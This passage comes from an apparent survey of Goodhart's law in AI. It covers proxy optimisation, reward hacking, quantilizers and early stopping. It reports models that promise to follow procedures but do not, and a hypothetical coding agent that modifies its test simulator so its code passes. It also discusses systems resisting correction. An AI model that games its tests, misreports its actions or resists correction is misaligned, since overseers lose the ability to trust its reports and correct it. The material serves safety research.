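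In their example of a strong case, V is never negative and averages 1, and errors tend to be largest where V is smallest. If the error has a power-law tail with a power of 3 and a minimum of 1, options scoring above 30 have an average V of about 1/900. With a power of 4, which gives a lighter tail, the average is about 1/27,000. Lighter tails lower the average here because they tie large errors more closely to low values of V. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence does not change the outcome when both tails are light, but they proved this only for normal distributions, and the example with errors of V² is a counterexample to any broader claim.

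Real proxies probably have errors that depend on the true value. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* argued that a human judge might rate ordinary research proposals well but fail completely on one containing superhuman manipulation. Such an error would not behave like random noise added to the proposal's true quality. Garrabrant called failures of this sort extremal. A co-author of the post, defending the word "catastrophic" against the earlier objection, said that extremal failures were probably more important overall, but that the theorems were meant to show that bad outcomes are possible even when error and value are independent.

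El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a less exotic case, a recommendation system that changes its users' tastes. Their measure of satisfaction greatly underestimated how easily those tastes change. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. But the version with the highest estimated satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best version reached 56,539. The formulas were invented, so the simulation shows only that one mistaken assumption can produce a very large shortfall despite a good overall correlation.

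### From unknown tails to a limit on optimisation

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) used these results to argue that developers should limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI. Their argument is the fullest recent case that the problem is unavoidable, and it starts with the training process. Training leaves some error even if the objective is perfect, though developers often assume that a trained model satisfies the objective they gave it. Three limits each cause error: the model can represent only some behaviours, it learns from limited data, and training stops before it finds the best solution. The objective won't be perfect either, because nobody can write down everything people want.

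Maier and colleagues argue that because nobody can express V as a formula, nobody can determine the tail of the error or predict when optimisation will start to do harm. Optimisation would avoid harm only if the error had a lighter tail than V, which they think is unlikely because the error can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves out. They conclude that the harmful regime is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. They also expect capable systems to seek resources and resist correction, because both help with almost any goal, so the harm would be an irreversible loss of control. In a summary for LessWrong, Maier and Maier wrote that pushing optimisation too far "likely leads to catastrophic Goodhart failures".

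The step from unknown tails to a harmful default is the weakest in the argument. If nobody knows the tail, nobody can rule out harm or call it likely. The claim that errors can grow in many respects is meant to fill this gap, but it gives a reason to expect errors, not heavy-tailed ones. If a proxy leaves out many independent features that each vary only within limits, the total error has a light tail. A heavy tail would need something more, such as feedback loops like those in the recommendation example, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest can produce power laws.

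Even a heavy tail would not be enough to make harm the default. With independent errors, the worst result is a return to the starting average. The unlimited losses that Maier and colleagues mention come from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, in which the worst options have the heaviest tails. Maier and colleagues treat the relative thickness of the tails as the main determinant of the outcome. But a heavier tail may only make the search useless, and a light one can do serious harm if bad options get the largest errors. To show that harm is the default, they would need to show that real proxies tend to overrate bad options in particular. The argument about resources and resistance might supply a reason, since a system that deceives its evaluators could be both dangerous and highly rated, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on that argument, and less on the tail theorems than it seems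 to.

Maier and colleagues make a stronger case about how little people can learn in advance. People can judge outcomes that they could never define in a formula, so developers can measure ordinary errors by comparing scores with careful human judgements. Rare errors are much harder to measure. If raters check 10,000 random answers and find none that is badly overrated, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A search through a million answers could then come across 300 badly overrated ones. Developers also can't use a sample of ordinary answers to determine what happens at scores far beyond any in the sample.

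The same lack of knowledge makes the proposed limit hard to apply. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting what a model can represent. They give no method for choosing the stopping point, and a margin is hard to set without some estimate of when further training becomes harmful. A limit might come too late to prevent harm. If the errors are normal and independent, any limit would give up true value without preventing harm.

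A case for a limit doesn't depend on the claim about a default, however. Suppose further optimisation has a 95% chance of gaining 1 and a 5% chance of losing 100. On average it loses about 4, so stopping is better even though harm is unlikely. If the possible loss is only 10, it gains 0.45 on average, so continuing is better. Maier and colleagues' strongest reason for caution is therefore that some losses could be irreversible. Where developers can see the damage and undo it, they can keep measuring V during training and stop when it begins to fall.

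## Theorems about what the proxy leaves out

The tail theorems treat the error in a score as a quantity, often random, added to the true value. But a proxy can also fail because its designers left out something that matters. A school's test results may be accurate and still not measure the quality of its music teaching. Several theorems describe what happens when an agent can raise its score by giving up things the score omits.

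### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by a list of features that people care about. More of any feature is better, but every feature uses limited resources, so beyond a certain point people can have more of one only by accepting less of another. Each feature also has a lowest possible level. The proxy covers only some of the features, and its score rises when any of those features increases.

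Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the agent's search for the highest score settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly without affecting the score, then use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy covers. The score would rise, so the original state did not have the highest score.

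Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers find well-being and diversity hard to measure, so the proxy covers only revenue and engagement.

Suppose that each feature has a minimum of 0, and that the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being. True value, the total of the four, is then 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, it can reach 5 of each feature, for the highest possible total of 20. But the proxy score keeps rising beyond that point until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at 0. The total is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

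The theorem assumes little about the agent, which can take any route through the possible states as long as it approaches the highest score. It makes stronger assumptions about the proxy, which must stay fixed, and about resources, which must always allow the agent to raise the score by giving up an omitted feature.

That last assumption can fail. Suppose a company's sales are x and its employees' health is y, true value is x + y, and the company can reach any combination where x + (y − 2)² is at most 4. Up to a level of 2, better health makes higher sales possible. An agent that maximises sales alone will choose x = 4 and y = 2, for a total of 6, while the best possible total is 6.25. The proxy omits health, but the shortfall is only 4% because the agent needs healthy employees to get a high score.

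Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered an agent that keeps every omitted feature constant. If the proxy ranks states correctly when those features stay fixed, any increase in this agent's score is also an increase in true value. They acknowledged that it would be hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and mostly unknown set of features.

### A worked example with two features

The philosopher Sven Neth studied the same model in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). One example has two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, but the proxy is x alone, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty. Neither feature can be negative, and resources limit the possible states to those where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20.

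The best state has about 3.32 of each feature and is worth 6.64. The state with the highest proxy score has no beauty and 4.25 of happiness, so it is worth 4.25. Whether optimisation leaves people worse off depends on the starting state. The table shows an agent that starts at (3, 3), uses up the spare resources and then trades beauty for happiness.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
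|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Each further gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty. Gaining the last 0.25 units of happiness means losing 2 units of beauty, but the agent still makes the trade because the proxy gives beauty no weight.

If people start at (2, 2), which is worth 4, full optimisation leaves them slightly better off, at 4.25. The agent might pass through (4, 2), worth 6, on the way, so true value can still fall well below its peak. The shortfall is about 2.4 from either starting point, because it depends only on the best and final states.

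Neth uses this shortfall to decide when a proxy is worth using. People who rely on the proxy lose 2.4 units of value, so they should measure and maximise true value instead if doing so would use up only 1 unit, but use the proxy if it would use up 3. This assumes that they fully optimise whichever they choose. Someone who could stop optimising the proxy when true value peaks would lose much less.

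### When omission causes shortfall and when it causes harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for conditions under which an omitted feature at its minimum is a disaster, since it isn't always. Their main condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the available resources or makes the world undesirable. More exactly, for any level of true value, the states that are within the resource limits and worth at least that much must form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the features' minimum levels. They proved that under this condition optimisation can push true value below any given level if an omitted feature's minimum is low enough.

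Neth argues that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because a feature's minimum may not be low enough to leave people worse off. In Neth's example, which satisfies Compactness, people who start at (2, 2) end up better off. If beauty could fall to −10 instead of 0, optimising the same proxy would end at about −5.7, and with a minimum of −100 it would end at about −96. The theorem therefore describes how bad things would get if features could fall far enough, which real features may not be able to do.

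Compactness is too strong because it excludes any measure of true value that has a lower limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks every state in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The proxy still leads to the same final state, but Compactness now fails because every feasible state is worth at least 0, and happiness and beauty can fall without limit across those states.

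Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Full optimisation of the proxy then guarantees a shortfall.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every possible state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start. Full optimisation then guarantees harm, with true value falling below its starting point.

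Neth's example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, because the best state includes beauty. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). Actual Balance is harder to satisfy from a worse starting point, so it gives more reason for caution when things are already going well.

These conditions also need less agreement about values than Compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only a set of best states, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking, which can be incomplete. People who doubt that anyone has a precise V could still accept both conditions.

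However, neither condition determines how large the loss is. With Neth's compressed measure of value, the start at (3, 3) is worth 0.998 and the final state 0.986, so people are only about 1% worse off even though Actual Balance holds. The conditions also don't determine when the decline begins. Neth's results concern the long run, and an agent that never gets close to the highest score may never cause the harm.

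The same theorem explains how a correlation can break under optimisation. Suppose people want x and use y as the proxy because the two have usually risen together. If x and y compete for resources, an agent that fully optimises y will reduce x to its minimum. The correlation held while nobody was giving up x to get more y.

### Proxies that cover everything but get something wrong

Designers who include every feature might still give one the wrong weight. Neth noted that the original model does not cover this case. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with a model in which developers have trained an agent to value everything that people value, though perhaps not in the right proportions.

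Cross and colleagues proved that such an agent can end up in any state where no feature could rise without another falling. If the set of possible states is limited, the worst outcome is therefore the worst of these efficient states. In their example, the objective of a restaurant's AI system includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the system could still serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody.

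How bad the result is depends on how wrong the weights are. In Neth's example, suppose the proxy now includes beauty but gives happiness too much weight.

| Weight of happiness relative to beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

A weight twice as large as it should be loses less than 3% of the best possible value. The weight would have to be 19 times as large as it should be to lose as much as leaving beauty out altogether. Including a feature with roughly the right weight can therefore remove most of the shortfall, even under unlimited optimisation. This result depends on the shape of the set of possible states. A straight frontier would instead produce a sudden jump to one corner.

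Cross and colleagues also studied proxies that agree with people about nearly every state. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit always leads to the lowest true value of any state. This condition is much stronger than either of Neth's.

In a world with a finite number of states, people and the agent each rate every state from 0 to 1. If people give no state a 1, a single mistaken rating by the agent is enough for catastrophe. In a railway example, people rate the four settings of two switches at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash. Garrabrant's example with the numbers from 0 to 1,000 works the same way, with one bad state out of 1,001. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and one mistaken rating could still be fatal.

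The result is less severe if some states are perfect. If 100 of 1,000 states deserve a score of 1, a catastrophic agent has to misjudge at least 101 states. It must underrate all 100 perfect states and overrate a bad one, because otherwise a perfect state would share the highest score.

When features vary continuously, no test based on ordinary sampling can exclude a catastrophe. Even if developers require the agent's ratings to be within 0.01 of people's ratings in at least 99.9999% of the states they sample, some proxy passes the test but has a narrow spike at the worst state. A stricter test only requires a narrower spike. The result assumes that the agent optimises without limit and so eventually finds the spike, and that developers sample from a continuous distribution, in which any single state has probability zero.

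Cross and colleagues emphasise that they proved only that such proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. They say the proxy in their proof is not very natural, and they would expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test were strong. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible value function. So the theorem rules out using the test as a guarantee, but it provides no evidence that training is likely to fail.

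### When no increase in score can do harm

A stronger guarantee would be that the proxy's score never rises while true value falls. Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy with this property unhackable. They studied such proxies in Markov decision processes, a standard model of agents that act step by step and collect rewards. As Cross and colleagues summarise the finding, essentially no unhackable pairs of reward functions exist.

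An example with random choices shows why the requirement is so strict. Suppose three plans have true values of 10, 6 and 0, and a proxy scores them 10, 4 and 0. The proxy ranks them correctly, so an agent that must pick one plan can never raise its score by choosing a worse one. Now suppose the agent can also toss a coin between the best plan and the worst. If it switches from the middle plan to the coin toss, its average score rises from 4 to 5, but the average true value falls from 6 to 5.

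The agent can therefore hack this proxy, even though full optimisation leads to the best plan. An unhackable proxy must be safe at every step, including steps the agent might never take. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns where the search ends. Optimising a hackable proxy does not necessarily do harm, and a proxy that improves true value at first can still lead to a bad outcome.

### How much information a safe goal needs

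In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much developers would have to tell a powerful agent to make its goal safe. They consider consequentialist goals, which depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent achieves them. The developers choose the goal once. The agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the plan with the highest expected score.

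Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by reference to two ignorant robots. The first knows nothing about its environment or what people want, so it acts at random and will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. They call the value of this behaviour the contemporary value. The second is superintelligent but pursues a randomly chosen goal, and it might rearrange the whole world. They call the resulting value the primordial value and assume that it is much lower. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold between the two, which makes it worse than the result of acting at random.

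One of their examples is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages occur because safety systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading is too high. The agent reduces outages by letting the readings go higher, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Developers could forbid either trick once they had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list.

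They proved that if the agent's average result reaches the safety threshold, its goal must contain at least this much information about what people want:

minimum information in bits = D / p

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is larger when the safety threshold is further above what a random goal would achieve. More exactly, D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, where the first coin's chance of heads is the safety threshold and the second's is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.

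The information needed grows as p falls because the developers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Identifying one safe outcome is little use if the agent can't bring it about, so the goal has to identify many. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the second coin has a chance of 0.001, D is about 4 bits.

| Highest chance of achieving one particular outcome (p) | Minimum information |
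|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 8 bits |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 1 in a billion billion | 500 million gigabytes |

Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to need an impractical amount of data. An outcome for the coding agent includes every future request, test and log, so specifying even one might take terabytes, and the developers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

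This relies on the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, so someone who learned that one blackout is bad would learn nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the values of different groups are still unrelated. The same formula applies, except that p is now the highest chance of achieving any outcome in a group.

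They argue that grouping probably wouldn't help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally easy to achieve. In their calculation, the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible, so p stays the same. This is the weakest part of the argument. A capable agent might have almost no chance of producing one exact record of a year's electricity supply, but a very good chance of producing some record in which the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt. If the chance for such a group is one-half, the minimum in the example falls to 8 bits. The theorem would then no longer show that a safe goal is impractical, although such a goal might still need more than 8 bits, because the formula gives only a lower limit.

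The theorem also assumes an agent that maximises a fixed goal with full knowledge of its environment. Marklund and colleagues say the theorem applies to objectives from modern AI development, but they note that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns. Such a system may not be maximising the objective. They leave open when these systems are safe, and whether developers could prevent catastrophe by continuing to update the goal.

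### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information above zero, there is a goal containing that much information and a level of optimisation pressure that together yield more than the contemporary value. The law requires that some of the plans that look equally good in advance are in fact better than others.

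The agent in this theorem balances getting a high score against staying close to a random choice among those plans. The mathematics is the same as for a KL penalty in language-model training. Increasing the optimisation pressure, λ, gives the score more weight.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 plans. The proxy correctly scores 500 of them at 0.4 and 499 at 0.6. The last plan is worth −1, but the proxy scores it at 1.

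| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Chance of choosing the bad plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.44 |
| 20 | 85% | −0.77 |

Whether the proxy is useful or ruinous depends on how strongly the agent optimises it. At moderate pressure, the agent chooses more of the good plans and only occasionally the bad one. At high pressure, it mostly chooses the bad plan, because that plan has the highest proxy score.

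Goldilocks' Law does not guarantee this for every proxy. It shows that a suitable goal and pressure exist, but not how to find either, and the improvement might be tiny. In the example, the best pressure is easy to find only because the table includes true values, which developers might not know.

### When inevitability depends on the assumptions

Some recent papers attribute reward hacking to the limits of evaluation. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) notes that reward hacking has continued across generations of models even though developers keep finding hacks and patching their reward models, and it takes this as a sign of a deeper structural cause. But persistence alone shows only that the patches so far have not been enough. The equilibrium in the title is a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. If developers check only some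 of what they care about, an agent may have no reason to put effort into the rest.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) had already studied a similar problem in economics, in which an employee divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, uses their result to explain why language models may neglect instructions about how to do a task. If training rewards the final text, a model may concentrate on the text and ignore the procedure.

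Shin's "RLHF Goodhart Inevitability" theorem (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) concerns the gap between what models promise and what they do. For example, a user might tell a model to open 50 files one at a time, and the model agrees but then processes them all in one batch. Shin assumes that the training reward depends only on the model's text, while the user also cares about its actions. Shin claims that for any highest-reward model whose actions vary, another model earns the same reward and serves the user better. Shin concludes that models will, on average, promise to follow procedures more often than they follow them.

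The conclusion doesn't follow from those assumptions alone. If two models earn the same reward, the reward doesn't favour either one. Training might produce the model that keeps its promises, especially if the original model already did. To predict a gap, Shin needs a further assumption about which model training tends to produce, for example that following the procedure takes effort the model could otherwise use to earn reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a tradeoff of this kind, which is why they can prove that omitted features fall to their minimum.

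Shin's experiments confirm that the gap can be large but not that it is inevitable. Shin tested six models from 2024 and 2025. Without extra emphasis in the prompt, none read the files individually in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 promised to in all ten of its sessions but never did. But one correction prompt fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it, and Shin calls the gap "a correctable default, not permanent". Telling the models not to read in batches raised compliance to at least 90% for four of the six, though GPT-4o stayed at zero. When Shin removed the tools for batch processing, average compliance rose to about 75%.

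Those changes affected the prompt or the available tools but not the reward that had trained the models, so the reward can't determine the size of the gap by itself. Results also varied greatly between tasks. Models recorded reasons for their decisions 97% of the time when asked, but hid private information before analysing a document only 4% of the time, even without a batch tool. Shin suggests that training rewards detailed explanations but not the order in which a model does things. This fits the results, but Shin did not measure the models' training rewards.

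Shin also argues that nobody can detect the gap from text alone. The proof defines the gap as the part of a model's behaviour that its text does not predict, so this is true almost by definition. The theorem can't determine how large that part is. If a model always reported its actions honestly, the text would predict them perfectly and there would be no gap. In Shin's test, nine people read only the text, and their majority verdict failed to recognise any of 15 sessions in which the model had followed the instructions.

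Developers can also change the assumption about the reward by scoring the log of a model's actions as well as its text. Shin's theorem then does not apply, because the reward depends on the actions too. The log may still leave out something that people care about, such as whether the model read each file carefully after opening it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would then apply to the new proxy, but only if careless reading helped the model score higher and training went far enough to exploit it.

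## Methods that limit optimisation, and what they guarantee

A flawed proxy often does little damage until an agent optimises it hard, so developers could limit how hard the agent optimises. Worley doubted that weak optimisation would do better than choosing at random, and Yudkowsky warned that the definition of the limit might contain a flaw the agent could exploit. Researchers have proved guarantees for several kinds of limit, but each guarantee requires developers to know something in advance.

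### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as how often people would take each action in the same situation. It ranks the actions by their scores and picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 1%, keeping the actions' relative probabilities.

The guarantee follows in two steps:

1. The top fraction has a total probability of q under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer never acts outside it, so it multiplies the probability of each action inside it by 1/q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.
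2. The expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost. If no cost is negative, multiplying each probability by at most 1/q multiplies the expected cost by at most 1/q.

With q = 0.01, a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted distribution therefore has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Developers don't need to know which actions are dangerous, because the bound holds however the harm is distributed across actions. As MIRI explained when it announced the paper, Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected score with the same protection. All of the harm might come from one action, so a fully protected agent can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. The agent does best by using all of that allowance on the highest-scoring actions.

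Unlike a quantilizer, a KL penalty does not cap how much more likely an individual action can become, and it can fail when scores have heavy tails. In the earlier example, the penalty allowed a model to raise the chance of an extreme error from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise it to at most 1 in 10 million.

In Garrabrant's example with the numbers from 0 to 1,000, only the highest score is wrong. The example shows what a quantilizer gains if the trusted distribution makes every number equally likely.

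| Numbers the agent picks from | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,001 | 500 | 499 |
| Top 100 | 950.5 | 940.5 |
| Top 10 | 995.5 | 895.5 |
| Only 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Picking from the top 100 is worth nearly twice as much as picking at random, so weak optimisation can do much better than chance. The factor 1/q is also the fixed limit that Worley asked for, because a more capable agent may rank the actions more accurately but still can't make any of them more than 1/q times as likely.

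However, the trusted distribution has to be good already. Half of the options in Yudkowsky's ten-option example are bad, so doubling the risk could make a bad choice certain. An agent that picked at random from the five highest scores would choose a bad option about 38% of the time. If it picked from the top two, that would rise to about three-quarters of the time, which is worse than picking at random from all ten.

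A quantilizer limits harm but can increase shortfall, because the cap applies to excellent plans as well as terrible ones. If people would find a cure for a disease in one attempt in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it in at most one attempt in ten thousand.

### Many choices in a row

The bound weakens quickly if an agent applies a quantilizer separately at each step. With q = 0.1, each choice can become up to ten times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so a particular sequence of ten choices can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. A sequence that originally had a one in ten billion chance could become certain.

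The agent could instead rank complete ten-step plans and pick from the top 10%, which keeps the factor at 10. Suppose each step earns a score between 0 and 1, and the trusted distribution makes every score equally likely.

| How the agent chooses | Average total score | Largest increase in any risk |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.0 | None |
| From the top 79% at each step | 6.0 | 10 times |
| From the top 10% of complete plans | 6.6 | 10 times |
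| From the top 10% at each step | 9.5 | 10¹⁰ times |

An agent that chooses step by step and wants to keep the factor at 10 can ignore only the worst 21% of actions at each step. It does better by ranking complete plans, but it can get most of the possible gain in score only by giving up the guarantee.

The factor of 10¹⁰ is a worst case. If the cost of a sequence is the sum of separate costs from each step, using a quantilizer at every step multiplies the total by at most 1/q. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2018) makes this assumption and develops a polynomial-time method for decisions over many steps. The work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so the method is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

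But assuming that costs are separate is risky. In one of Taylor's examples, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the trusted distribution gives each choice a 50% chance. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1 in a file, which it runs as a program after a million minutes. Each trade looks harmless and is at most twice as likely as under the trusted distribution. Together, the trades could form a dangerous program that random trading would almost never produce.

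### When quantilizers help and when they don't

The basic bound concerns costs, but developers also want to know how much true value they will get. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restated Taylor's result in those terms. Suppose that the proxy never underrates an action, and that it overrates actions by an average of at most k under the trusted distribution. Then:

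average true value ≥ average score − k/q

This limits disappointment as well as harm, because the average score can exceed the average true value by at most k/q. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and k is 1. Imitating the trusted distribution guarantees an average true value of 49. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees 85, but with q = 0.01 the guarantee falls to −0.5, because the possible error grows faster than the score. The best q here is about 0.14, but developers can work that out only if they know k.

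The guarantee disappears if the proxy can also underrate actions by any amount. Suppose two actions are equally common in the trusted distribution, and the proxy leaves out a benefit of 1,000 from one and a loss of 1,000 from the other. The two cancel out for someone who imitates that distribution, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes the harmful action if it scores slightly higher. Carey proved that exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee in this case. If the proxy can overrate an action only up to a known limit, but can underrate one by any amount, either imitation or full optimisation gives the best guarantee.

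In *When to use quantilization*, a post from the same year, Carey thought that an AI with a general, autonomous task would face enormous hidden effects in both directions. Carey left open whether quantilizers could safely do narrower tasks that still matter a great deal. Carey also warned against a common alternative, in which an agent maximises its score minus a penalty for unusual actions. Such an agent tends to take the same action every time, which makes that action a million times more likely if it had a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted distribution.

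Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, using recordings of people playing as the trusted distribution:

- In Mountain Car, the agent should drive to a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should hop forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

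In all three environments, agents that maximised the proxy got high proxy scores but low true reward, and the quantilizers did better than these agents. But only one quantilizer clearly beat imitation, in Hopper with q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments, including Video Pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers did not match the theory exactly because they had only a sample of human play and could copy its best part only approximately.

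### Whether the limit has a loophole

Yudkowsky's warning applies to a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold. The Arbital entry *Mild optimization* describes an AI that has to paint one car pink and accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Building a second AI that maximises the chance of a pink car would meet that threshold, so the threshold does not prevent maximisation.

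A quantilizer resists this loophole if building a maximiser is rare in the trusted distribution. If people would build one once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in ten thousand. But if the trusted distribution describes how programmers solve hard problems, and 1% of them would write a powerful optimiser, those optimisers could make up the entire top 1%, and the quantilizer would then always write one.

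Developers would probably have to learn the trusted distribution from data, which would introduce errors. Suppose a model of human behaviour wrongly gives dangerous actions a total probability of 1 in 100,000. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking one on each attempt, however high they score. It can magnify the mistake, as Yudkowsky would expect, but by a factor of at most 1/q, which is 100 here. His warning therefore has less force here than against repairs whose flaws a maximiser can search for without limit.

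The guarantee also assumes that the trusted distribution doesn't change in response to the score. A commenter on Carey's post compared quantilizers to paying teachers a bonus for passing a threshold, which gives them no reason to chase the highest test scores. Good teachers who care about their pupils could pass without teaching to the test. The reply was that teachers might exploit the measure as far as they could, and then nothing limits how much of their measured performance is false. If the top teachers have all learned to cheat, choosing among them at random gives no protection.

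Developers still have to choose q. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Jeremy Gillen, 2023) suggested basing it on a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how badly a learned proxy can perform on cases outside its training data. The less reliable the proxy, the less the agent would optimise it. A commenter replied that this limits the damage from Goodhart's curse but doesn't solve it. Developers would also always be tempted to allow a little more optimisation, and might learn only afterwards that they had gone too far. Each halving of q only doubles the possible risk, but ten halvings multiply it by about 1,000.

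### Why true reward turns down, and when to stop

Developers could also let an agent optimise normally at first and stop it before true value falls. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues worked out when to stop in Markov decision processes, the step-by-step decision problems that Skalse and colleagues had studied.

An agent's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The possible combinations of frequencies form a shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction across it. The angle between the true reward's direction and the proxy's measures how much the two rewards differ.

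If the proxy points north and the true reward points north-east, each unit of movement north raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.71. Eventually the agent reaches a wall, the limit of what is possible, and can raise the proxy further only by following the wall. If the wall leads 60° west of north, each unit of movement along it still raises the proxy by 0.5, but lowers the true reward by 0.26 because the agent is now heading 105° away from north-east.

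True reward can keep rising after the agent reaches a wall. This would happen if the wall led only 30° west of north, since the agent's heading would then be 75° from the true direction. But an agent that always takes the steepest route up the proxy can never turn back towards north, and each new wall may turn it further away. A fall in true reward therefore becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

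To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated random pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. True reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Falls tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, but the number of states made no significant difference. The 19.3% depends on how the rewards were generated, so it isn't an estimate of how often real AI projects will fail. It also includes every fall from the peak, even when true reward ended no lower than it started.

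Their stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The agent should stop before the first step for which:

proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × length of the proxy vector

In the example, the proxy vector has length 1, so if the agent's heading is at an angle α to the proxy, the proxy gain per unit of movement is cos α. The true reward could lie up to θ from the proxy on the side away from the agent's heading, which would put it α + θ from the heading. Movement lowers the true reward only if this angle is more than 90°. A step is therefore safe for every possible true reward as long as α is at most 90° − θ, or equivalently, as long as cos α is at least sin θ.

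With θ = 45°, the agent has to stop at the wall, because a gain of 0.5 is less than sin 45°, or 0.71. If developers knew that θ was at most 20°, the agent could continue, because sin 20° is 0.34. On the steepest route α never shrinks, so no later step would be safe. Stopping at the wall gives the highest guaranteed true reward of any point on the route.

The rule prevented a fall in all of the experiments, where the researchers knew the true reward and could calculate the angle. But the agent also lost a lot of true reward by stopping early, from an average of about 10% in the randomly generated worlds to 44% in one where it had to avoid a cliff. In more than 80% of cases there was no fall to prevent, and the rule often stopped the agent anyway. When there was a fall, the researchers' fitted trend suggests that stopping early increased true reward on average only if the fall was larger than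 about a fifth of the reward's full range. Individual results varied widely around that trend.

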